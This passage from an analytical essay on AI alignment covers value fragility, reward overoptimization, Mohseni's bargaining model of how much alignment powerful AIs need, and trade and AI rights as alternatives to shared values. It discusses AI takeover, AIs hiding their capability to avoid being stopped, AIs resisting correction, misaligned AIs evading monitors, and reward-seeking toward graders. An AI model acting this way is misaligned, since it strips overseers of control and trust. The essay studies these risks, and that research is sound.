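Diminishing returns usually satisfy the second condition, if each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it takes. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete goal that a robot could pursue to the end while the human's utility keeps returning to a tolerable level. In the music and gardens example, the third condition fails because neither good can fall below zero, so the loss stops at 29%.

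In the social network example, utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started, whichever two of the four attributes the designers include in the goal. A goal can therefore look successful for a while before it does any damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar curve in language models. They used one large model in place of human judgement and trained other models to imitate its judgements. When they optimized answers to raise the score from one of these imitators, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

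Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drop the fourth condition, which is about power, by letting the human see what the robot has done and revise its goal at regular intervals. This does not help much if the robot may waste resources. It could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, and its goal always names the attributes the human currently cares about most, it makes the human better off, at least for a short distance from where it starts. The human can set a new goal before it goes further. If the robot can also leave the attributes not named in its goal alone, repeated revision leads to the best outcome the human could have.

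A robot with an incomplete goal can benefit people only if it changes the world slowly enough for them to react and does not hinder them from changing its goal. The same incomplete goal can ruin them if the robot acts too quickly. This supports the claim that the alignment an agent needs depends on its power relative to others, and the relevant power here is speed.

However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not establish everything Yudkowsky claims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made an informal argument similar to the theorem, that a system whose goal omits some variables will often push them to extreme values. Carlsmith comments that this "really doesn't cut it" as an argument for the fragility of value. Omitting a variable means giving it no weight at all, which is a large mistake. The theorem does not cover an agent that cares about everything people care about, but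 in slightly wrong proportions.

### A friend ten times smarter

Most people's friends are roughly that kind of agent. In 2020, two AI alignment researchers argued online about whether one could trust such a friend with more power. The more optimistic one admitted to being confused about human values but considered friends more or less aligned, meaning that superintelligent AI systems like them would be broadly fine. The other answered that friends seem aligned only because they cannot pursue their aims very hard.

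The optimist then asked whether the world would be better or worse if a friend became ten times more intelligent, or could stop time for everything except themselves and a laptop. The pessimist thought it would be worse. People bumble, so most of their efforts cancel out, but a much more effective friend who was not exactly right about how to do good could do harm that incompetence now prevents.

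The pessimist's examples of well-meaning rulers who did harm were Stalin, who collectivized farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu, who closed Japan, and Hugo Chávez, who nationalized industries. These examples are weak evidence. The optimist had already suspected that any such rulers either had not meant well or had spent most of their power on keeping it. The pessimist also conceded that dictators gain power without getting better at foreseeing consequences, whereas the friend would gain both.

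The optimist asked whether, if making your friend ten times smarter would be bad, making them ten times dumber would be good. It would be very surprising if humans happened to have exactly the ideal amount of intelligence, so the optimist assumed that the pessimist cared about relative intelligence and thought it best for friends to be about as clever as you are. The optimist then asked what would happen if everybody, including you, became smarter by the same factor.

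The pessimist did not accept that reading, arguing that more intelligence makes people more dangerous even if everybody gets it, unless something else restrains them. Chimpanzees may not lead very happy lives, but one chimp wanting a lot of bananas doesn't put the species at risk of extinction.

The two researchers were worried about different things. In the town with food and water, only shares matter, and giving everybody ten times as much doesn't change them. The friend who can stop time has gained relative power, because nobody can object until the friend has finished. If everybody learned to make a deadly virus at home, nobody would gain relative power, but everybody would be in more danger. Equal power protects people when they can respond before the damage is done. So the harm an agent's values do can depend on its absolute power as well as its relative power.

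Neither researcher said how close a friend's values would have to be. The optimist complained that the pessimist gave no argument for the claim that Goodhart effects are strong.

### Noses and boredom

Grace thinks that Yudkowsky's examples tell us little about small differences, since each leaves out a whole component of value. Human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But AI systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace suggests that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, made by a person trying to write down human values from memory. Writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009 than it is now, when AI systems learn from large numbers of examples. Grace also cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.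 It isn't obvious that it would be a disaster if an AI cared a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy.

The town example gives Grace some support. Suppose a ruler controls all 100 units but values food and water in the proportion 60 to 40, so that she maximizes food^0.6 × water^0.4. She buys 60 units of food and 40 of water, and the townspeople lose 2%. If the proportion is 90 to 10, they lose 40%, and they lose everything only if she gives water no weight. So a ruler whose values are slightly wrong does little harm even with complete power, although the value is fragile.

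But this ruler still chooses between the same two goods, and critics of the comparison with faces doubted that a powerful agent would keep to such ordinary options. A face generator produces typical faces, while an agent trying to get as much as possible of what it values looks for the option with the highest score. Earlier image systems that optimized for a recognition score produced nightmarish pictures. A defender replied that planning might work more like generating faces, with a system proposing plausible plans and choosing a good one among them. One critic answered that this gives up quality for typicality, and that most good futures would look strange to us now.

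Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares now give a more qualified answer than "value is fragile" might suggest. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "no" to the question "Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?" In principle, a designer who understood the subject well could build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they deny that a "mostly aligned" AI would produce a mostly acceptable future. An AI may behave well 95% of the time today for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome later. Researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs, but these will differ in many ways from the first AI powerful enough to make mistakes irreversible. They do not think such an AI has to be vastly superhuman, and the one in their book's fictional catastrophe is not far beyond human level.

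Yudkowsky has also shifted his argument. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky explains that the book does not rely heavily on the old fragility thesis. He thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI whose values are only slightly off, such as one that cares about love, life and novelty but not music. He now expects an AI that gets some of our values roughly right on its training examples, but whose favorite outcome is far from those examples and nothing like what we hoped for.

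AI systems' ability to learn what human faces look like is good evidence that they can learn a complicated human concept without leaving out whole parts of it. It is weaker evidence about what a system would choose if it searched for the best possible example of that concept and nobody could stop it. Grace's argument is therefore most reassuring about agents that don't search as hard.

### Choosing the best, or ruling out the worst

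Some powerful agents may not search that hard. Grace describes a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. Grace thinks humans are perhaps not very far along it. An AI system could forecast sales and plan strategy for Walmart without considering how to manipulate everybody's brains, because it was built to act like somebody running a shop. Buyers may even prefer such systems, since many employers would rather have staff who predictably follow the rules than staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

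In a later essay, Carlsmith grants that value is fragile for an agent that tries to bring about the best possible long-term future. But we mostly want a safe AI to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. A value used as a filter in this way may not need to be as accurate as one used as a goal. Similarly, sorting pictures of cats from other pictures requires a less accurate idea of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible.

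Suppose Bob and Sally have slightly different ideas of honesty, which agree in nearly all everyday cases. If you trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation, the difference gives you reason to be less certain about Bob, but not to assume he will lie. The same would hold for an AI that had learned something close to honesty. Carlsmith says there are at least underdeveloped arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless futures, but he has seen no similar argument that slightly wrong filters, such as honesty that is slightly off, lead to attempts to seize power.

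A filter such as honesty can fail in several ways. An AI may care about honesty, but not enough to give up a very large gain from lying. If it cares too much, it may become too cautious to be useful. It may also get around the filter by finding a route to power that requires no lies, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. The more routes to power it has, the more easily it can find one. A clerk who refuses to lie or steal has few ways left to take over a town, but an agent with thousands of ways to do so may find hundreds that involve neither. For this reason, Carlsmith requires only that an AI behave safely at the level of capability it has, in the situations it will actually meet.

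## How much alignment does a given level of power require?

Carlsmith asks only that an AI behave safely at the level of capability it has, which is a lower standard for a weak AI than for a strong one. Mohseni's bargaining model of November 2026 gives a formula for how fast the standard rises. The AI in this model understands human welfare correctly but may care too little about it compared with a goal of its own.

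### Bargaining over one unit of resources

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1. The AI's payoff is a weighted average:

(1 − α) × output of the AI's own goal + α × human payoff

Here α is the AI's alignment. As before, the output of the AI's own goal is its capability κ times its share of the resources. If humans get less than they need to keep things running, this output is also multiplied by the AI's independence θ.

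Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Mohseni takes this as the humans' baseline. AI makes resources more productive, so humans can get back to the baseline with 1/*s* of the resources, or a tenth if *s* is 10. The AI's baseline is what it would have with all the resources and no help from humans. Required alignment is the lowest α that leaves both sides above their baselines.

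Mohseni predicts the bargain using a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it is left with if bargaining fails. The two sides agree on the division that makes the product of their gains over these points largest, with extra weight for the side with more bargaining power.

When two people haggle over a bicycle and cannot agree, the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money, so neither is worse off. Humans might end up worse off after a failed bargain with a powerful AI, because it might fight them or just outbid them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni calls the fraction of their baseline that humans would lose this way their cost of conflict, δ.

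Suppose δ is 0.5. Humans would have 0.32 without an agreement, so any offer above 0.32 is worth accepting, even though they had 0.63 before the AI arrived. A shopkeeper who pays protection money is in the same position. Paying is better than having his windows broken, and the arrangement may be entirely peaceful, but he would be better off if the gang had never come.

### What humans can get from an AI that does not care about them

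An AI with an alignment of 0 gives humans resources only to buy what they supply. If it took everything, it would still produce a fraction θ of its full output, where θ is its independence. Human cooperation is therefore worth at most 1 − θ of that output, and the AI will never give up a larger share to get it. For both sides to end up above their baselines, 1 − θ must exceed both the share that restores the human baseline and the share that keeps humans working. If these shares are 0.1 and 0.05, exchange can work only while θ is below 0.9. Capability does not affect this condition because it multiplies every output equally.

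Even when a good bargain is possible, humans may not get it. A mine that cannot run without miners may still pay them just enough to turn up. Similarly, if the AI depends on humans completely but has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give them only the 0.05 that keeps them working. Their payoff is then 0.39, well below 0.63.

Humans can also threaten the AI with losses. If the AI no longer needs them, it will leave them their tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of its full output when bargaining broke down. If humans could destroy 50 units of output, an AI with a capability of 100 would lose half its output, so it would leave them the tenth. An AI with a capability of 1,000 would lose only a twentieth, so it would not. Mohseni does not count an arrangement that rests only on such threats as mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better if there were no humans.

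### The price of a tenth

Once an AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, they stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Leaving them the share they need, *x*, costs the AI κ*x* of its own output and gives humans their baseline payoff *b*. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if α*b* is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*. Rearranging gives a lower bound:

required alignment ≥ κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

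Mohseni proves this for any method of dividing the gains, as long as each extra unit of resources helps humans no more than the one before. He also finds the exact requirement in the limit where the AI has all the bargaining power. It is κ / (κ + *m*), where *m* is how fast the human payoff is rising with resources at the point where humans regain their baseline. With *s* at 10, *x* is 0.1 and *m* is about 3.7, which gives these figures:

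| AI's capability | Lower bound on alignment | Requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The human need is the same in every row, but a more capable AI gives up more by meeting it. A landowner who lets his neighbours keep their allotments gives up little if he could only grow potatoes on the land. If he could build a tower block there, he has to care about his neighbours much more to let them keep the allotments.

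The individual figures mean little because they depend on the units of payoff. Suppose the AI makes paperclips and packs them in boxes of ten. If we count boxes, its capability is 10 and the lower bound is 0.61. If we count paperclips, its capability is 100 and the lower bound is 0.94, although nothing about the AI has changed. Mohseni therefore claims only that required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, which holds in any fixed units. The ratio of the weight on humans to the weight on the AI's own goal may be clearer. In the lower bound, this ratio must increase tenfold whenever capability does.

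An AI with an alignment of 0.8 meets the requirement at a capability of 10 but fails it at 100, even when the AI has all the bargaining power. The model assumes that an AI's alignment stays the same as its capability grows, so only the requirement changes. This supports the second of the four claims about alignment and power, that how much alignment an agent needs depends on its relative power. Someone could still call the AI "aligned" at 10 and "misaligned" at 100, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer those labels. Because the model assumes fixed alignment, it provides no evidence about whether power changes values.

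Mohseni does have a result about AIs concealing their capability. If humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding has a small enough downside, then aligned and misaligned AIs both have a reason to look weak. So an AI that hides its capability is not necessarily misaligned.

How much alignment is required also depends on what counts as acceptable treatment. Mohseni's standard is whether humans are better off than before AI. He uses it because optimists about cooperation with AI promise that outcome, and he does not defend it as the right standard. A standard that required only human survival would take less alignment, and one that required an equal division would take more.

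Before an AI is fully independent, required alignment never falls, and usually rises, with any of three quantities:

- **Independence.** The AI loses less by paying humans less.
- **Bargaining power.** The AI gets more of whatever there is to gain.
- **The humans' cost of conflict.** Humans will accept a worse offer.

Mohseni considers a hypothetical path on which all three rise with capability. On this path, humans need a third of the resources, so exchange could in principle keep them above their baseline until the AI's independence reaches about 0.67. But exchange stops doing this at about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power has also grown by then.

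### More than one AI, more than one group of people

So far we have considered a single AI, but in practice there would be many, with different values. In Mohseni's model, even a caring AI with large resources could not look after everyone by itself if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep.

Suppose two AIs each control half of a yearly output of 100. The first gives humans 20 and reinvests 30, while the second reinvests all 50. The next year the second AI controls more than half, and its lead keeps growing. Eventually the first AI's entire output is less than humans need. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources falls short of the requirement for a single AI, the human share eventually drops to the baseline share or below. Each AI with substantial resources must therefore meet the requirement, and a high average is not enough.

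Penalties can stop misaligned AIs from spreading. If aligned AIs leave humans a share of 0.2, a misaligned AI that leaves them nothing has an advantage of 0.2. Suppose monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate 30% of what each one has. The expected penalty is 0.15, so the misaligned AIs still spread. Confiscating half would raise the penalty to 0.25, and they would die out. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs become more common, and past a certain point penalties no longer stop them. This assumes that the AIs that keep the most resources are the ones that multiply. Developers who choose which systems to copy could select for something else, and Mohseni counts their choices among the penalties.

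Treating humanity as one party is a strong assumption too. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until the group that supplies it gets no more than it would have without an agreement. This happens no matter how much the AI needs the input, so a group keeps its bargaining power only if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

Mohseni computes an example in which 5% of people control such an input, perhaps computer chips. This elite needs no alignment from the AI until the AI's independence exceeds 0.92, while the other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5. Much of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the 95% have less bargaining power and lose more from conflict. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. But undercutting is one reason to expect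 them to have less bargaining power. Their fate then depends on how the elite treats them, which Mohseni calls the alignment question "asked of people".

### Will humans lose their leverage?

The steep requirements in the table apply only after humans have lost their leverage, and Mohseni assumes that they will lose it as AI grows more capable. Forecasts differ widely on when, or whether, AI could do without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

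Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human hand, or work for years without expensive repairs. Much knowledge is also not written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable. She also suspects that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies.

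Even if Lee is right that AI will depend on people for decades, people could lose most of their bargaining power long before that dependence ends. Lee himself thinks that an AI could in theory run a society by giving orders to workers who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes people would not put up with it. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while still needing humans for important physical tasks, which would put those humans in the position of the miners.

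Having a job does not guarantee leverage either. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In this model, people may keep some work that growth does not depend on, but their wages approach the cost of the computing that would replace them, and labour's share of total income approaches zero.

Humans could also stop AI development while they still have leverage. In Mohseni's two-period version, they do this when they expect a worse deal later, even if some later division would suit both sides better. They can't rely much on the AI's promise of good terms if nobody can enforce it once the AI is stronger. More alignment can make these wasteful halts more common. In his worked example, they occur in 65% of cases when the AI's alignment is 0 and in 86% when it is 0.8, because a kinder AI gives humans a better deal now and so more to lose.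 The halts disappear only when alignment is above about 0.995.

### Would humans be cheap to keep?

One objection is that AI could make the economy so large that humans need only a tiny part of it. Mohseni agrees that growth would reduce the share of resources needed to satisfy humans. If human productivity *s* always equals capability, the alignment required when the AI has all the bargaining power stays at about 0.73, whether capability is 10 or 1,000. It stays at about 0.96 if *s* is always a tenth of capability, and at about 0.21 if *s* is always ten times capability. Near-perfect alignment is therefore necessary only if the AI's use for resources grows faster than human needs fall. Mohseni thinks this is possible, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

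An AI that cares nothing for humans has no reason to spend even a tiny part of its resources on them, however powerful it becomes. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that keeping people physically alive would take extremely little of a powerful AI's resources, probably delaying its industrial expansion slightly. A small motive might then be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* on their book's website, that the AI would first need to have that motive. Most people could easily afford the sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they don't feed it.

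Others doubt that a small motive would be enough. In the online exchange *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, one participant defends this inference by pointing out that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

In Mohseni's model, both sides can be right, depending on how little humans need compared with what the AI could do with the same resources. With *s* at 10 and capability at 1,000, an AI acting freely gives humans nothing until its alignment passes 0.99, because each unit it gives up could have produced so much of what it wants. An AI that cares slightly about humans then gives them no share rather than a small one. But if *s* is a billion, so that a billionth of all resources would restore the human baseline, an alignment of about three in a million is enough.

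A second objection is that an AI that doesn't need humans could leave them alone. Matthew Barnett has argued along these lines, adding that such an AI would have less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that if the AI can get what it wants without touching anything humans have, humans' cost of conflict is zero and they keep their baseline, though they no longer gain from the relationship. They lose only if the AI wants resources they use, which it could get without starting a war. For example, if it can turn energy into computing, and computing into whatever it values, it may outbid people for energy.

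Mohseni adds a version in which humans value being able to correct the AI as well as having resources, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing this ability altogether. Correction interferes with the AI's goal, so the AI has some reason to resist it. Suppose humans put a fifth of the weight in their payoff on control, and the AI's goal has a value of 1. If full control would let humans correct the AI half the time, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.71 to accept it. If they could correct it every time, it needs at least 0.83, so better oversight requires a more willing AI. The required alignment does not grow with capability, but it applies even to an AI with modest goals that humans could easily satisfy.

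### Can an AI have enough?

Mohseni's claim that required alignment approaches 1 depends on the premise that, as an AI's capability grows, the value to it of another unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans at their baseline. This is a stronger premise than that the AI has an insatiable goal, which means only that more resources are always worth taking.

The difference matters a great deal. So far the AI has valued its output in direct proportion, so that twice as many paperclips are twice as good. The same calculation works for an AI with diminishing returns. Here is the alignment it needs under full AI bargaining power, with *s* at 10:

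| How the AI values its output | Capability 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |
| By its square root | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| By the logarithm of 1 + output | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| By 1 − e^(−output), which levels off at 1 | 0.10 | under 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

All four AIs always want more resources. As they become more capable, the alignment required of the first two rises towards 1, though slowly for the second. For the third, it stops rising at 0.23. For the fourth, it falls, because that AI gets nearly everything it wants from a small part of the resources.

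Mohseni tested the premise by solving the model at 16,384 combinations of its parameters, once with goals whose value grows with capability and once with goals whose value does not. With goals of the first kind, 42% of the combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999, while none required as much as 0.9 with goals of the second kind. Goals of the second kind make the problem easier but don't solve it, because 63% of the combinations still required some alignment. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

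Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown that real AI systems would have such demanding goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, power is useful for almost any goal, but this does not establish that AIs would seek it to the point of disempowering humanity. They would do so only if some goal were so strong, or their other values so weak, that the goal outweighed everything else.

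This is a fair criticism of the step from "power is useful" to "the AI will take it all", and Mohseni supports his premise partly with similar arguments about usefulness. Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o if it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for good moral reasons. This is some evidence that it understands human values, but little evidence of how it would weigh them against a goal if it had far more power to pursue it.

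AI systems' attitudes to risk can indicate the shape of their preferences. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and various sure amounts. An agent that values every token equally would treat the gamble as worth 10 tokens, while one that values each additional token less would accept a smaller sure amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 at 9.3, and GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral. Newer models tended to calculate the expected value and choose the larger number, whatever the tokens stood for, although Claude Opus 5 remained more cautious.

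A model that treats twice the amount as twice as good resembles the first row of the table. But the questions were mostly hypothetical bets with even odds, and the model may have answered them as arithmetic problems with a correct answer. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the results may not predict how a model would act as an agent.

Developers may also be able to choose the preferences of future systems. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to value resources by a curve like the one in the last row of the table. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and ends up with nothing if it fails. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Under their example curve, an offer of about $394 is enough, even if the AI sees only a 51% chance that humans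 will pay. Spread over time, this comes to about ten cents a day. They also suggest that risk aversion is a large part of why humans so rarely try to take over the world.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil this kind of preference in four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as if it had that description in front of it. All four became more risk-averse. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on the original questions. For the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and all four models showed a stronger preference for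 immediate reward. It remains uncertain whether the trained caution would hold if an AI had a real chance to take over the world, because nobody can safely test that.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from preferences that AIs may already have. If an AI mainly wants a high score from its grader, developers can easily give it one for as long as they don't catch it doing anything dangerous. This desire is like hunger, which is not a noble motive, but a person who might steal when starving can be good when fed. Satisfying the desire can be dangerous, however, if the AI also has a weaker desire to disempower its developers, because it is then free to concentrate on that.

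Both proposals work while the AI has something to lose, but they have trouble with an AI that is nearly certain of winning. Thornley and MacAskill say that a deal is possible only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it is 99.9% sure that a rebellion would succeed, it would have to be even surer that humans would pay. At this level of power, the AI has to care about people at least slightly. The required alignment in the last row of the table is almost 0, but an AI whose alignment is exactly 0 would still take everything, because it would always prefer to have slightly more.

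## Can trade and law replace shared values?

A baker and her customers do not have to love each other to trade bread for money. Each side treats the other well because doing so serves its own goals, which is alignment by incentives. Strangers have lived together on these terms for thousands of years, so perhaps people could also live safely beside powerful AIs whose goals are quite different from theirs. But philosophers have long asked whether such terms can protect anyone who is much weaker than the rest.

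### Too weak to be dangerous

Thomas Hobbes argues in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or by joining with others. Equality alone leads to conflict, because people who can all hope to win will fight over what they want and strike first out of fear. But nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, so everybody has a reason to accept peace under a ruler who can enforce it. Anyone the others could not hurt would lack this reason. Hobbes accepts this in chapter 31, where he derives God's right to rule from irresistible power and adds that a man with such power could have ruled everyone as he saw fit.

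In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will. In his view, people keep rules of property because the rules are useful to them, and we would gain nothing by keeping such rules with creatures who could neither help nor harm us. Hume thought animals were in this position. He added that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to think the same of those peoples, and to abandon all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

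Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) to theories that treat justice as a bargain for mutual advantage between rough equals. Such theories leave people with severe disabilities, the citizens of poor countries and animals to other people's charity. She thinks they confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. A baby cannot help write the law or give anything in return for being protected, but the law can still exist partly for the baby's sake. For Nussbaum, the weak have claims of justice because they have dignity and can live well or badly, regardless of what they can offer others.

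Nussbaum's objection is about what the strong owe the weak, while much of Hume's argument is about what gives the strong a reason to restrain themselves. An orphan may have a right to an inheritance that her guardian could safely steal, but she will get the money only if the guardian is honest or somebody else steps in. If Nussbaum is right, the weak have claims that trade cannot secure, so it matters even more that the strong care about justice.

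### A paperclip maximizer with a job

In 2024, Matthew Barnett pointed out that an AI can meet Christiano's definition of alignment either because of incentives or because it shares your values. To illustrate alignment by incentives, Barnett imagines someone hiring an AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips. The AI does its job well and spends its wages on paperclips. Both sides are better off, even though neither shares the other's values.

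Barnett thinks giving an AI our own values would be far harder than making deals with it, since in the most demanding version of that goal even a slight error would be disastrous. How hard alignment looks therefore depends on whether you expect deals with AIs to hold. If you do, you can consider an AI "aligned enough" even if it wants very different things from you.

In the future Barnett sketches, AIs own property, sell their labour and buy what they want. Humans may no longer earn much, but they start out with most of the capital and can live on that and on government welfare. Barnett gives several reasons why the AIs would not simply take it from them:

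- AIs would inherit our norms, and people disapprove of robbing the old even though the old are physically defenceless.
- Every AI will itself become obsolete one day, so it has a reason to oppose a custom of robbing the obsolete.
- Theft on that scale would weaken the laws that AIs need in order to make long-term plans.
- A plot to take over could fail, and each additional ally makes it more likely to leak.
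- A very able AI could get rich by working.

The norms in this list are partly a matter of values. Barnett accepts that AIs may need some cultural assimilation and inclination to compromise before they treat humans reasonably well, so he lowers the standard for their values but does not remove it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects even unaligned AIs to share many human social and moral concepts. He would bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would human children who do not share his exact values.

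The economist Robin Hanson takes a similar view in *Prefer Law To Values*. He argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, sharing a law for settling disputes matters most. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, we need not care much what it is. In the same essay, Hanson compares living with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner has few skills to sell, so she mainly wants the locals to respect her property. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people have learned to keep the peace with foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties, and that others need only be similar enough to us to use these methods.

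*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, agrees that differences in taste hardly matter between people who each want things for themselves. If a stranger prefers croquet to sex, you lose nothing. But the reply argues that an AI that wanted you to have what you like would be far better for you than one you had to trade with. It compares what you gain by trading with the world economy to what you would gain if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing you. Even if trade is safe, it may be a poor substitute for shared values.

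### Honest when nobody is looking

Barnett uses population growth to argue against the fear that any powerful agents with different values make us worse off. Every birth slightly reduces your share of the world's power. Yet Barnett doubts that you would be better off among 800 million people than among eight billion, because a larger population invents and specializes more, which lets you do more with a smaller share. He thinks the same may hold in a world of 80 billion human-level agents, nine tenths of them AIs. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* similarly objects that the usual case for expecting an AI takeover "proves too much", since the world is full of agents who have different goals and do not try to take it over.

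These comparisons work best for agents about as powerful as humans. Barnett accepts that things could end very badly if the AIs were warlike, were not part of our culture, or formed a natural coalition against humans.

One critic replied that population growth is harmless because most people care about each other, at least a little. The critic guessed that about 1% of people cooperate only when it benefits them and will lie or steal as soon as it is safe, and thought even they do a lot of damage. If the population grew tenfold and all the newcomers behaved this way, the result would be terrible. Businesses rely on employees and partners who mostly keep their word when nobody is looking, and even fraud is possible only because people are used to trusting each other.

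Barnett answered that self-interest already motivates most of what people do for strangers, as Adam Smith wrote of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. A sensible selfish person obeys the law because she can rarely be certain of getting away with a crime and does not want to be a victim herself. If people were wholly selfish, gifts to charity might fall from 3% of the economy to nothing, but everyone would still have to trade for food.

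An example with invented numbers shows when Barnett's answer works. A shop assistant could take $200 from the till, but would lose $30,000 in future earnings if his employer caught him. If the chance of being caught is 10%, his expected loss is $3,000, and he will leave the money alone even if he has no conscience. If the chance is 0.1%, his expected loss is only $30, and he will leave the money alone only if he would give up an expected gain of $170 to stay honest.

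This helps explain why Grace expects incentives to restrain a narrower range of values in more capable agents. A cleverer assistant can alter the accounts and is therefore harder to catch, and one with access to the company's bank account has more than $200 to gain. In either case, his employer needs him to be more honest. The extreme case is someone like the shepherd in Plato's story of the Ring of Gyges, who can make himself invisible, so only his own values can restrain him.

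The critic and Barnett can therefore both be right about ordinary life. Self-interest is enough to keep most transactions honest, because most cheating is risky or gains little. Decency matters in the remaining cases, and an agent's power affects how many there are.

### Contracts in place of war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, offers the most detailed proposal for living with AIs that do not share our values. It starts from the fact that AI systems are property. A company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and usually has a commercial reason to do so. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist.

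Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which humans and AIs each decide whether to attack, meaning that they try to disempower the other side permanently. The payoffs are the same for both sides:

| | The other side attacks | The other side does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **You attack** | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| **You do not attack** | 0 | 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

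Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects deletion. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans gain 5,000 by exploiting AIs that obey them, and this right moves 1,500 of that to the AIs. The AIs then get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, while the humans keep 3,500, which is more than they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if exploiting obedient AIs gained humans 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. AIs might also doubt that humans would honour such a right for long, since humans would have to give something up every day to do so.

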